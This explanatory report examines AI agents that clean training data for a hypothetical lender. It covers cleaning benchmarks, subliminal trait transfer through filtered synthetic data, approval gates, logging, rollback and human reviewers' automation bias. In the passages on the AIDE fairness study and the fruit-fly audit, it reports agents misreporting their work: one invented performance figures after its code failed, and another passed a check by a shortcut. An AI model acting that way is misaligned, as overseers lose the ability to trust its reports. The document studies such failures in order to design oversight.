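That benchmark included only simple statistical repairs. Few tests of language-model cleaners from 2025 and 2026 measure the decisions of a model trained on the cleaned data, and fewer still compare them across groups of people. Most resemble the test of TabClean by Wang and colleagues, which counted correctly repaired cells.

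High scores on such tests may not carry over to a lender's records. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in a table of films with invented ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy at repairing release years fell from 91 to 18 per cent, although the table still contained the candidate years. A model similarly has no outside knowledge of an ordinary borrower to draw on. The researchers also assigned famous films to the wrong directors to test whether models would follow the table. Under the standard prompt, commercial models changed 68 to 100 per cent of these entries to the real director. Instructing them to rely on the table cut this to between 0 and 40 per cent.

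In *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, Fadlallah (2026) planted errors in financial, clinical and environmental data. A conventional profiling program was better at finding them than any of the language-model agents tested, scoring 0.561 out of 1 against 0.421 for the best agent. That agent made no harmful changes, but it also made no direct repairs.

A few studies measure accuracy after training. Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025), in *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, corrupted three training tables and had language models clean them without changing the training procedure. None of the language models fully recovered the lost accuracy. They could detect an impossible value in a single row but usually missed errors visible only across many rows. In a table of hotel bookings, the researchers had added 10 to every lead time in 2016, and no model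 detected the change. In another table, one model correctly found that fish consumption looked too high in some landlocked countries, then multiplied the figures by 0.3 without giving a statistical reason.

Errors that affect a whole category matter most for fairness. A bank branch that records late payments as defaults creates the same kind of error as the one in the hotel lead times. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well be better at finding such errors. But the agents could repeatedly check their work against the test data used for their final score, so the reported gains are probably too high.

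Other results are more favourable. *FlowPipe* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to help assemble data-preparation steps. The system reached average accuracies of 0.896 and 0.912 on two collections of datasets, compared with 0.806 and 0.813 for the previous best. Its pipelines also transform and combine columns, so cleaning accounts for only part of the gain. In *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), automatic label correction raised a news classifier's accuracy from 71.17 to 75.50 per cent.

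Synthetic data has produced more mixed results. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) had language models and agents turn textbooks and other documents into questions and answers on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. They then trained other language models on a general instruction dataset, with and without the new material. Adding it often lowered the models' scores, although the team's own agent raised one model's finance score by nearly 20 points.

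In the test closest to a high-stakes decision, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) asked two agents to build a skin cancer classifier from more than 17,000 images with skin-tone labels (*Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*). The instructions ranged from a plain request to a precise fairness target with suggested methods, and each agent made seven attempts at each version. The researchers tested the classifiers on 656 other images and compared them with classifiers designed by human experts.

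The agents' classifiers were less accurate than the experts' and had larger performance gaps between skin tones. With the most detailed instructions, all seven pipelines from one agent, AIDE, tried to correct the gap, often by reweighting the images. These corrections didn't help, because the classifiers were often little better than guessing for the darkest skin tones. In some early runs, a software bug stopped all of AIDE's programs from working, but the agent still wrote a report with invented performance figures. A reviewer who read only the report would have had no reason to suspect that the figures were invented.

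The experiment tests agents that build a whole pipeline, so it can't isolate the effect of their changes to the data. The agents also ran on older models, mainly GPT-4.1. In a separate study of label repair, *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025), a language model corrected people's labels on subjective texts. On a dataset of reclaimed slurs, the method did noticeably worse on in-group data than on out-group data.

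### Traits that survive filtering

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through synthetic data with no visible connection to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Reading the generated examples and filtering out unsuitable ones can both fail to catch this.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer containing anything but numbers and separators. A "student", a copy of the same original model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists. The student is then more likely than before to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

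The filter fails because the teacher's choice of numbers carries the trace, though researchers still disagree about the details. Nief and colleagues cite one experiment in which the effect disappeared when the student ignored the positions where the teacher and an ordinary copy of the model would have chosen different digits.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the teacher and student in the original experiments had to share a base model or behave very similarly. In tests by Nief and colleagues, the effect also depended on LoRA, a training method that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small add-on, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. They did not find the effect in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the opening instruction. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when given the instruction it had trained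 with, but in only 12.9 per cent without it, close to the original model's 8.9 per cent.

Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait survives when each student model becomes the next teacher. They trained the first teacher to prefer owls and gave every later model only filtered numbers. The first generation of students mentioned owls in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of the three chains for having teachers that produced plenty of usable data. Without the usual opening instruction, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but the researchers still detected the trait in its internal activity. A test that uses only one set of instructions could therefore miss the trait.

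More recent work suggests that a shared base model makes transfer stronger but isn't necessary for it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting values, training texts and sizes. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on numbers from a Qwen model named cats in a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen student did so in 57 to 80 per cent. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models that also process images can pass on preferences for animals and faces through numbers, though the strength of the effect varied widely.

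A model that only scores data can have a similar effect. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model wrote numbers or invented syllables, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. Training on the scores moved the student towards the same animal in 17 of 48 experimental designs.

These experiments are most relevant when one language model writes or scores the training data for another, such as a medical chatbot. They provide no evidence that a trait would pass from a language model to the hypothetical lender's linear credit model. A fondness for owls is also very different from a bias against certain patients. Still, a hospital that buys synthetic examples would have reason to ask which model wrote them, and to test the trained chatbot as well as read the examples.

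### The harm from uncleaned data

Leaving the data uncleaned also harms people. In the worked example, going back to the old model would restore loans to four good payers in group B but take them away from 50 in group A. A lender might still find the wider gap between the groups unacceptable, but looking for a repair that helps both groups would be better than keeping the original errors.

The results of the benchmark by Guha and colleagues are more favorable to cleaning than one would expect from its title. Filling in missing values improved accuracy more than three times as often as it reduced it, and label repair improved equal opportunity in 17 of 21 configurations. Only outlier repair showed little benefit in this benchmark.

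The order of the steps can also matter. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) combined removing duplicates and malicious examples with reweighing. On one of its two datasets, the model was less fair when reweighing came first. The weights depend on how many people are in each group, so deleting records afterwards can upset the balance the weights were meant to create.

Manual cleaning would not guarantee fairer data either. *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (2026) found that cues from an expert swayed practitioners' cleaning decisions, and that such biases persisted across job roles and seniority levels.

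## Recording, approving and undoing changes

A lender can let a software agent find errors in training data and propose repairs without letting it apply them directly. In a controlled pipeline, the agent works in a separate copy of the data and logs each change. Automatic tests check the batch, and an approval gate holds it until a person accepts it or it meets a rule that a person has approved. The lender then saves the result as a new version, retrains the model and monitors its decisions. If something goes wrong, the lender returns to the earlier version (rollback).

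Suppose one of the hypothetical lender's 2,000 label flips this month concerns a freelance designer who repaid a loan on time. The label repair program flags the label as an error, so the agent proposes to change "repaid" to "defaulted". Several steps in the pipeline could catch this mistake.

### A separate copy for the agent

Programmers do something similar with Git, a tool that keeps every version of a program's code and lets people work on separate "branches" before merging their edits. In *GitLake*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an equivalent for data at Bauplan, a company that employs half of them. Whenever a table changes, the system saves a commit, which lists the current version of every table. Starting a branch only creates a new pointer to a commit and usually takes less than a tenth of a second. The agent writes to its branch, and everyone else sees the old data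 until somebody merges the branch.

The merge publishes all the altered tables at once. If it published them one at a time, a crash halfway through the lender's monthly run could leave new labels next to old incomes.

A branch can be merged without a person's involvement. In Sheng and colleagues' example code, the branch goes into production as soon as the run succeeds and a verification function passes it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to enforce human approval in the system itself where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. For the lender, that would mean denying the agent's account permission to merge.

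Sheng and colleagues checked their design with a formal model and found that a failed run can leave a half-finished branch open. Another agent could start from that branch and later merge the result into the live data.

### What a log entry contains

The log should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct a change and reverse it. For the designer's loan, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
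|---|---|
| Record and time | Loan 218,407; 3 March, 02:14 |
| Old and new value | "repaid" → "defaulted" |
| Rule and model version | Label repair rule 4.2; February credit model |
| Reason | Suspected clerical error: default probability above 0.60 |
| Confidence | 0.70 |
| Borrower's group | Freelance |
| Approver | Head of credit risk (the rule); nobody (this record) |
| Data version | March, batch 2 |

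With the version numbers, the lender can find every other record that the same rule changed. The recorded reason shows whether a change was meant to correct a supposed clerical error or to even out two groups. For other operations, the log needs different details. It has to keep the whole record for a deletion, the source records and which model wrote the example for a synthetic example, and the old and new weights for a reweighting.

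Logging the borrower's group is not enough, because a changed record mainly affects future applicants. The lender therefore also needs an entry for the whole batch, with the number and direction of the flips in each group and their effect on approvals in a trial retraining. Timestamps for the reviewer's work are also useful. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections or very fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping.

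The US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain recommend recording data changes in a cryptographically signed, append-only ledger (*AI Data Security*, 2025). An organisation signs the original data, and whoever makes a later revision signs that revision. A lasting update goes in as a new entry rather than overwriting the old one. Each time a training run opens the database, the software should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies advise aborting the training and auditing the whole database.

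A hash chain can make tampering visible. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text, and changing a single character produces a different code. Every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone deletes the designer's entry or alters its old value, the next entry no longer matches. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) used hash chains in a simulated credit pipeline, and all 540 logs, totaling 43,814 records, passed verification. An insider who controls the whole log could still recompute every later hash. The lender could guard against this by regularly depositing the latest hash with an outside auditor.

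None of this shows that a change was right. The agent's mistake about the designer would pass every signature and hash check, because nobody tampered with it. The agencies wrote mainly about attackers and corrupted data. They also recommend software that detects and removes suspicious records before training, and those removals are automatic data changes that need the same review.

The advice that the person who made a change should sign it is also hard to apply when no person made it. In Akhtyamov's simulation, the log lists the gate's service account. The lender would do better to record the agent's account and require a signature from whoever approved the rule or batch.

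### Automatic tests

Some tests can cover the whole batch with very little work. Suppose freelancers hold 1 per cent of the lender's 400,000 loans but account for 120 of the 2,000 label flips, or 6 per cent, and 110 of those 120 go from "repaid" to "defaulted". Counting the flips by group and direction would reveal this before anyone opened a loan file, although it couldn't show which flips were wrong.

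The lender can then train a trial model on the branch and compare it with the current model on a fixed set of past applicants. The agent must not be able to change the labels in that set, because it could then make its own edits look better than they are. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025) describes a similar division of work for fixing broken pipelines. An engineer writes the acceptance test, the agent works on a branch, and the platform runs the test independently. The engineer then supervises the merge.

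Akhtyamov's October 2026 simulation measured the effect of such a gate in compliance screening, where a program decides whether to flag a customer whose name matches, for example, a sanctions list or a critical news report. At first, the program must flag certain matches if the person owns at least 25 per cent of a company. Partway through a stream of 23,000 cases, the official interpretation changes. In one version the threshold rises to 40 per cent, and in others some types of match stop counting or the ownership calculation changes. The old rules now raise too many false alarms, and an automatic search proposes edits to them.

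The gate tests each edit on past cases. It calculates

improvement = (b − c) / n

where b is the number of errors the edit fixes, c is the number of new errors of the same kind, and n is the number of cases where that kind of error is possible. The edit passes if the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement is above zero, and if it spoils no more than 0.5 per cent of the cases that the current rules get right. The system logs the result before it deploys anything.

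One proposal was to stop flagging people with formal designations, such as sanctions listings. Among 4,561 cases that should have been cleared, it removed 287 false alarms and added four, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points. But the gate rejected it because it would have produced wrong results in 864 of the 6,696 cases that the current rules got right (12.9 per cent).

For comparison, Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a simpler check that accepted any edit with fewer visible errors among recent cases:

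| Over 90 runs | With the gate | With the simple check |
|---|---|---|
| Edits proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Edits accepted | 144 | 550 |
| Accepted edits that increased errors on separate past cases | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with more than 10% of necessary flags missed | 0 | 49 |

The simple check failed because staff reviewed every flagged case but only 5 per cent of the cleared ones, so an edit that stopped cases from being flagged seemed to remove errors. Similarly, a lender learns which borrowers default but rarely learns which refused applicants would have repaid, so a data change that makes the model refuse more people can look like an improvement.

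The gate also needs up-to-date labels on past cases. When Akhtyamov left the old interpretation's labels on them, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly correct. A person therefore has to write the new interpretation as a rule, which relabels the past cases automatically. A mistake in that rule would bias every later edit towards the wrong answer.

The tolerance of 0.5 per cent was also too strict. In the hardest version of the task, the system found the correct rules in only five of ten runs, because random noise in the simulation pushed the right edit over the limit. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the system found the correct rules in all ten runs, and no harmful edit got through.

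The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. As Akhtyamov acknowledges, the separate cases came from the same synthetic stream as the gate's test cases and were labelled by the same rule, so an edit that passed one test was almost certain to pass the other. The comparison with the simple check is more informative, though the size of the difference depends on the assumed 5 per cent audit. The proposals came from a random search, without a language model, over a short list that contained the right answer. Akhtyamov did not simulate human approval or include protected characteristics such as sex or race. The edits also changed an agent's rules, whereas the lender's agent changes training records.

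The lender could still adopt both conditions for its trial model, but it would have to apply the second to each group separately. Freelancers hold only 1 per cent of its loans, so a model could start getting about half of their cases wrong and still stay within an overall tolerance of 0.5 per cent.

### Approving a rule or approving a record

Reading all 20,000 changes at two minutes per record would take about 667 hours a month, or the work of four full-time employees. The one minute assumed earlier is barely enough time to open a loan file. Sheng and colleagues expect verification to become the bottleneck in systems like theirs, because agents can explore faster than people can review.

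The lender can instead approve the rule behind the changes. Suppose one rule changes a loan's label from "defaulted" to "repaid" whenever the payment ledger shows that every instalment arrived on time. A reviewer can understand that rule completely, and ordinary code can confirm that each change met the condition. Another rule makes the same change whenever a model gives a repayment probability of at least 0.90. The lender retrains that model every month, so a manager's approval of the rule in March would cover a different set of changes in April.

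An approval should therefore name the version of the rule and of any model it uses, and lapse when either changes. Before approving, the manager should see a dry run that lists every record the rule would alter. Some records may still need individual review. IMDA describes a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent that can ask for fresh approval when a command resembles a pattern the user has already approved but looks riskier. The lender's gate could likewise hold back a flip if the borrower differs greatly from the borrowers in the cases the manager examined.

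*Governing Cloud Data Pipelines with Agentic AI* (Kirubakaran, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2025) tested a design in which agents propose repairs to a data pipeline and software checks each proposal against written policies. People had to intervene over 70 per cent less often than in a conventional pipeline. That figure measures the work saved, not how many bad proposals the policies stopped. The agents also dealt with crashes and changes in table format, where it is much easier to tell whether a repair worked than whether a change to a repayment label was correct.

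### How many records to check

Approving a rule doesn't show how often it is wrong, so the lender also has to check some records. Suppose it draws 300 of the 20,000 changes at random, which takes ten hours to review, and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of drawing n clean records would be about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

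p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a sample of 300, the bound is about 1 per cent, or 200 wrong records. One error in the sample would raise it to about 1.6 per cent, or more than 300 records.

The sample is much less informative about small parts of the batch. Label flips make up a tenth of the changes, so only about 30 of them will be in the sample. Freelancers account for 2 per cent of the changes, or about six in the sample.

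| Changes | Total | In the sample, all clean | 95% upper bound | Possible wrong records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 300 | 1% | 200 |
| Label flips | 2,000 | 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| Freelancers' records | 400 | 6 | 39% | 157 |

Even if a sample of 300 contains no errors, more than a third of the freelancers' changes could therefore be wrong, and the sample would probably not include the designer's loan. Stratified sampling addresses this by drawing a separate sample from each group and each type of change. Checking 59 of the freelancers' records would take two hours and, if none contained errors, would lower the upper bound on that group's error rate to 5 per cent. Reading all 400 would take just over 13 hours.

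The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error they see. In practice, people often miss many errors, and if they miss half, the bound of 1 per cent becomes 2 per cent. The calculation also requires a random sample. If an agent instead sends the changes it is least confident about, reviewers may find more errors, but the results provide no bound for the rest of the batch.

### Before, during or after

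Approval before a change is the only review that can stop a bad label from affecting any applicant, but it delays every batch and uses the most staff time. With monitoring, the lender accepts the change, watches the new model and can still stop it. An audit comes even later, so it can use evidence that didn't exist when the change was made, such as whether borrowers repaid, but by then the model may have decided thousands of applications.

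Lending models are harder to monitor than many other systems. The lender can see approval rates and loan officers' overrides within days, but a borrower may take a year or more to repay. By then the lender will have retrained the model at least twelve times.

The NSA guidance suggests that gradual changes more often come from drift (a natural shift in the data) and abrupt ones more often come from an attack. The damage from a faulty label repair program could also look gradual, because its wrong flips can build up from month to month. Comparing each month with the one before might miss this buildup. A better comparison would be with a model trained on the same loans with their original labels.

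IMDA sets out four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to auditing actions afterwards. In one of its case studies, the company Dayos chose between such levels for an agent that handles internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether the company could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. About 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, run automatically with biweekly audits. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval, and the agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

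The definition of reversibility for training data should include the effects of a change as well as the data itself. The lender can restore the designer's label in seconds, but it can't easily undo a refusal that sent another applicant to a more expensive lender. The number of altered records is also a poor guide to the number of people affected. It is better to count how many past applicants in each group would get a different answer from the trial model. If the change particularly affects one group, the case for prior approval is stronger even when the total is small.

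Some changes depend on a value judgement, such as whether men and women should have equal shares of positive labels in a lender's training data. A reviewer can find clerical errors by checking every record against payslips, but this check cannot show whether the lender should have made the change. A senior manager has to make that decision before the software runs and record the reasons for it.

Applied to the lender, these criteria might lead to the following arrangement:

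| Change | Main concern | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Removing extra zeros when a payslip gives the correct income | Few; documents settle it | Approve the rule, audit later |
| Filling in 12,000 missing incomes | Estimates may fit some groups badly | Approve the rule, check a stratified sample before training |
| Flipping 2,000 repayment labels | Can reverse other people's decisions | Approve each flip |
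| Permanently deleting records | Nobody can restore them | Approve before deletion |
| Reweighting or flipping labels to equalise groups | Value judgement | Senior manager decides first |

Having a reviewer approve each label flip would take about 67 hours a month, which a lender of this size could probably staff. The reviewer would also see the designer's file and could check the payment ledger.

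Guidance on AI agents from several governments in May 2026, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, also calls for human approval "where the cost of error is high", such as when deleting critical records. In its notice on the guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) tells organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. A lender following this advice would let an agent correct formatting errors first and repayment labels much later. IMDA adds that a system should refuse an action by default when no approver is available, which for the lender would mean using last month's model for longer.

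### Testing whether a change caused a decision

Suppose the designer's label and the other flips get through, and the new model refuses an applicant who asks why. The lender can train a second model without the flips, keep everything else the same, and compare the two:

effect = score with the change − score without it

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of a whole stage of training by comparing how the model behaves with how it would have behaved if that stage had not happened.

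The applicant in the earlier example scored +0.08 without the 2,000 flips and −0.02 with them. The batch lowered the score by 0.10, taking it below zero, and so caused the refusal. Restoring only the designer's label would raise the score by 0.00005 and leave the refusal in place. A lender that tested one record at a time could truthfully report that no single change caused the refusal, so it should test the whole batch or all the changes a single rule produced. If later steps in the pipeline used the flipped labels, the lender should also rerun those steps.

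More complex models can be sensitive to a single record. In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) studied how including one person in the training data affects the prediction for someone else. They examined deep neural networks on real data, including networks that made few errors on new cases.

Such models also raise a problem that the lender's linear model doesn't have. Least-squares regression gives the same answer every time, but a neural network may start from random values and process its examples in random order. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) expresses the output of one training run as

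output = average output over many runs on the same data + random noise

One retraining with a different result may therefore show only noise. The lender would have to train one set of models with the flips and another without them. If 17 of 20 models refuse the applicant with the flips and only 4 of 20 without them, the flips probably mattered. Counts of 12 and 10 would be too close to show whether they did. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the number of models needed grows with the inverse square of the margin of error, so halving the margin takes about four times as many models.

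For some people, a model's prediction may depend largely on chance. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that about 20 per cent of predictions on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, were close to a coin flip across repeatedly trained models. The method in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) was to train 101 models on random resamples of the data and compare their predictions for each person. Resampling changes the data as well as the random settings, so the figure probably overstates how much predictions would vary if models were retrained on identical data.

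*f-INE* (2025) proposes a statistical test that accounts for this randomness when measuring a record's influence. Other methods avoid retraining. Zhang and colleagues estimate how each training step affects the finished model, then add up the effects of the steps in a stage. This suits a large model whose developer used the altered data in a separate stage. It's less useful if the altered records were mixed in with all the others, and the result is an approximation. Retraining the lender's linear model takes little computation, so the lender has little reason to estimate.

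### Undoing a change

When the lender discovers the mistake about the designer, it can restore the old label, but the model in use will keep making the same decisions. The weights it learned from the altered data are stored separately, so changing the table doesn't affect them. The lender has to retrain or replace the model.

The quickest fix is to switch back to the last model trained before the bad batch, if someone kept it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency includes kill switches and rollback in its standard for AI agents, to restore "the last known safe state". To restore that state, the lender needs matching versions of the dataset, the model and the code that connected them.

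Fully retraining a large model may cost too much. *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (2024) defines the goal of machine unlearning as updating a model as if certain records had never been in its training data. But the lender needs the designer's record back with its original label, and removing it would lose a correct example of a freelancer who repaid.

Restoring the whole February dataset would also discard the good repairs made since. With the rule version in the log, the lender can reverse only the label flips. It then has to rerun the later steps, because any weights or label repair thresholds calculated after the flips depend on the wrong labels.

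The NSA guidance warns that bad data can compromise both the models trained on it and any other models built on those. If the lender's faulty credit model helped choose April's label repairs, those repairs need review too. The log should therefore record which earlier datasets and models were used to produce each new one.

Some of the missing information can't be restored. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) examines systems whose decisions influence the data they collect next, so changing a record also changes future data. If the faulty model refused freelancers for three months, the lender has no repayment records for the loans it didn't make. Correcting the old labels won't supply those records, and freelancers will remain underrepresented in the training data until the lender starts lending to them again.

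The refused applicants need a separate remedy. If the lender kept their applications, it can score them again with the corrected model and contact the applicants it should have approved. By then, some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

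## How well human reviewers catch bad changes

A reviewer who must approve each of the lender's 2,000 label flips could see from the payment ledger that the freelance designer repaid. But the agent's proposal comes with a reason and a confidence of 0.70, and the reviewer may accept it without opening the ledger. This tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking is called automation bias.

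Many organisations depend on people to catch bad output from AI systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. In the experiments closest to the lender's case, researchers give people machine-made labels, program code or medical answers and count how often they accept a bad one.

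### Annotators who see a suggestion first

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 online workers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main dataset had 200 excerpts in which New Yorkers discussed the pandemic, and 20 possible labels for themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, one as a plain list, one as a list marked as coming from AI, and one with the labels already highlighted on the form.

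| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per annotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The suggestions saved no time, although the groups that saw them had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers. They did no worse on questions that tested whether they understood the task, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result.

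The experiment can't show whether the labels got worse, because there is no agreed right answer about which themes a conversation contains, and GPT-4 may have identified some that the unaided workers missed. But the reviewed labels were clearly not independent of the model, which matters to anyone who uses them later.

One such use is to test a model. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against the human ones with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against those of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The scores rose because the workers who wrote the answer key had seen the model's answers, not because either model had improved.

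The labels can also be used to train models. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which someone based a health decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's list found 19. The researchers did not train a model on these labels, but a model trained on the second set would learn to apply the category more as GPT-4 does, even though a human had signed off on every example.

The lender could make this mistake without noticing. The agent can't edit the fixed test set, but its errors can still get in if the people who correct the test labels have just read its proposals. A second reviewer who sees the same proposal adds little protection, because both reviewers may agree with the agent rather than with the evidence.

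### Catching planted errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the US to check ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports, a task with right answers. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand and planted errors in some.

Workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A wrong repayment label probably belongs in the last group. The word "defaulted" looks normal in a loan record, so the reviewer has to know how the lender defines a default to see that it's wrong.

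The researchers randomly varied three features of the task and scored the last seven figures, four of which were wrong:

- Half of the workers had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer figures that were correct, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66. (The difference in accuracy disappeared in a regression with other factors.)
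- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. This had no clear effect on the later answers.
- Half of the workers could win a bonus of £0.75 for being in the most accurate tenth. This had no clear effect either.

In the first result, people were more reluctant to reject anything when rejecting meant extra work. The abstract presents this as a harmful mental shortcut, but whether it does harm depends on whether wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting is worse. In the lender's case, rejecting a label flip takes no extra work because the old label is still there. Rejecting an estimated income may require the reviewer to find the real one, so bad estimates are more likely to get through.

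Some of the workers had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics, however, rejected more correct figures. These are correlations, so they don't show that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work.

A smaller study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), tested people with relevant skills. It had 36 programmers work with an AI coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Although participants were warned that the automatic tests covered only basic functions, they fixed only 28 of 71 faults that passed those tests (39 per cent). In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed faults that made the tests fail.

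The designer's label is a silent fault of this kind because it passes every automatic check. If the lender's reviewers also caught only 39 per cent of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 2.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Advanced Python programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent faults and beginners fixed 17 per cent, but these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the faults they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, but the extra time may be a result of having to fix the faults they caught.

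Halfway through, participants learned how well their first three solutions had worked. The share of silent faults they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Everyone got this feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

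### Doctors who check AI advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The doctors answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

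There were 48 decisions in which the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. In 17 of them (35 per cent), the doctor abandoned the right answer. Most of these doctors thought that a cited source supported the AI:

| Doctor right, AI wrong | Doctor gave up the right answer |
|---|---|
| At least one source seemed to support the AI | 15 of 23 |
| No source seemed to support it | 2 of 25 |

Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing sources at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder in other ways. The result is still a reason to be careful about what the lender's reviewer sees. An agent's stated reason can work like a citation, and a reviewer who reads "default probability above 0.60" may feel that somebody has already checked. Showing the payment ledger first would be safer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave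 clinicians systematically biased AI advice. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Other studies report much smaller numbers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6 per cent of observations, and improvements were more frequent.

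These low figures are good news for patients, but they are shares of all cases, including those in which the AI was right. Calculated the same way, the dermatologists' 23 lost answers are 3 per cent of 736 decisions. A lender pays a reviewer to catch the agent's mistakes, so it is more useful to know how often the reviewer resists when the agent is wrong. The dermatologists failed to resist about a third of the time when the AI was wrong.

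The crowdworker results therefore show the direction of the effect on clinicians, but not its size. Doctors also follow bad advice, but they often resist it because they know the subject. Online workers labelling strangers' conversations had much less knowledge to check GPT-4's suggestions against. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether domain experts would be less affected.

The evidence for underwriters is weaker still, because none of these experiments tested them. Beck and colleagues list as an open question whether loan officers would behave like the workers in their experiment if rejecting an AI recommendation meant extra paperwork. An experienced underwriter should be better than a crowdworker at spotting a label that breaks the lender's own rules. But the crowdworkers checked ten figures each, while the lender's reviewer would check 2,000 flips every month. The experiments were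 too short to show how that workload affects attention.

### Oversight in a biology laboratory

Experiments like these measure how often people miss errors that researchers already know about, while fieldwork can find errors that nobody thought to plant. Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology team that tests AI agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. *The Oversight Fallacy*, their report for the research institute Data & Society, distinguishes between steering an agent beforehand, monitoring it during the run and auditing its work afterwards.

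The auditing example concerned the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

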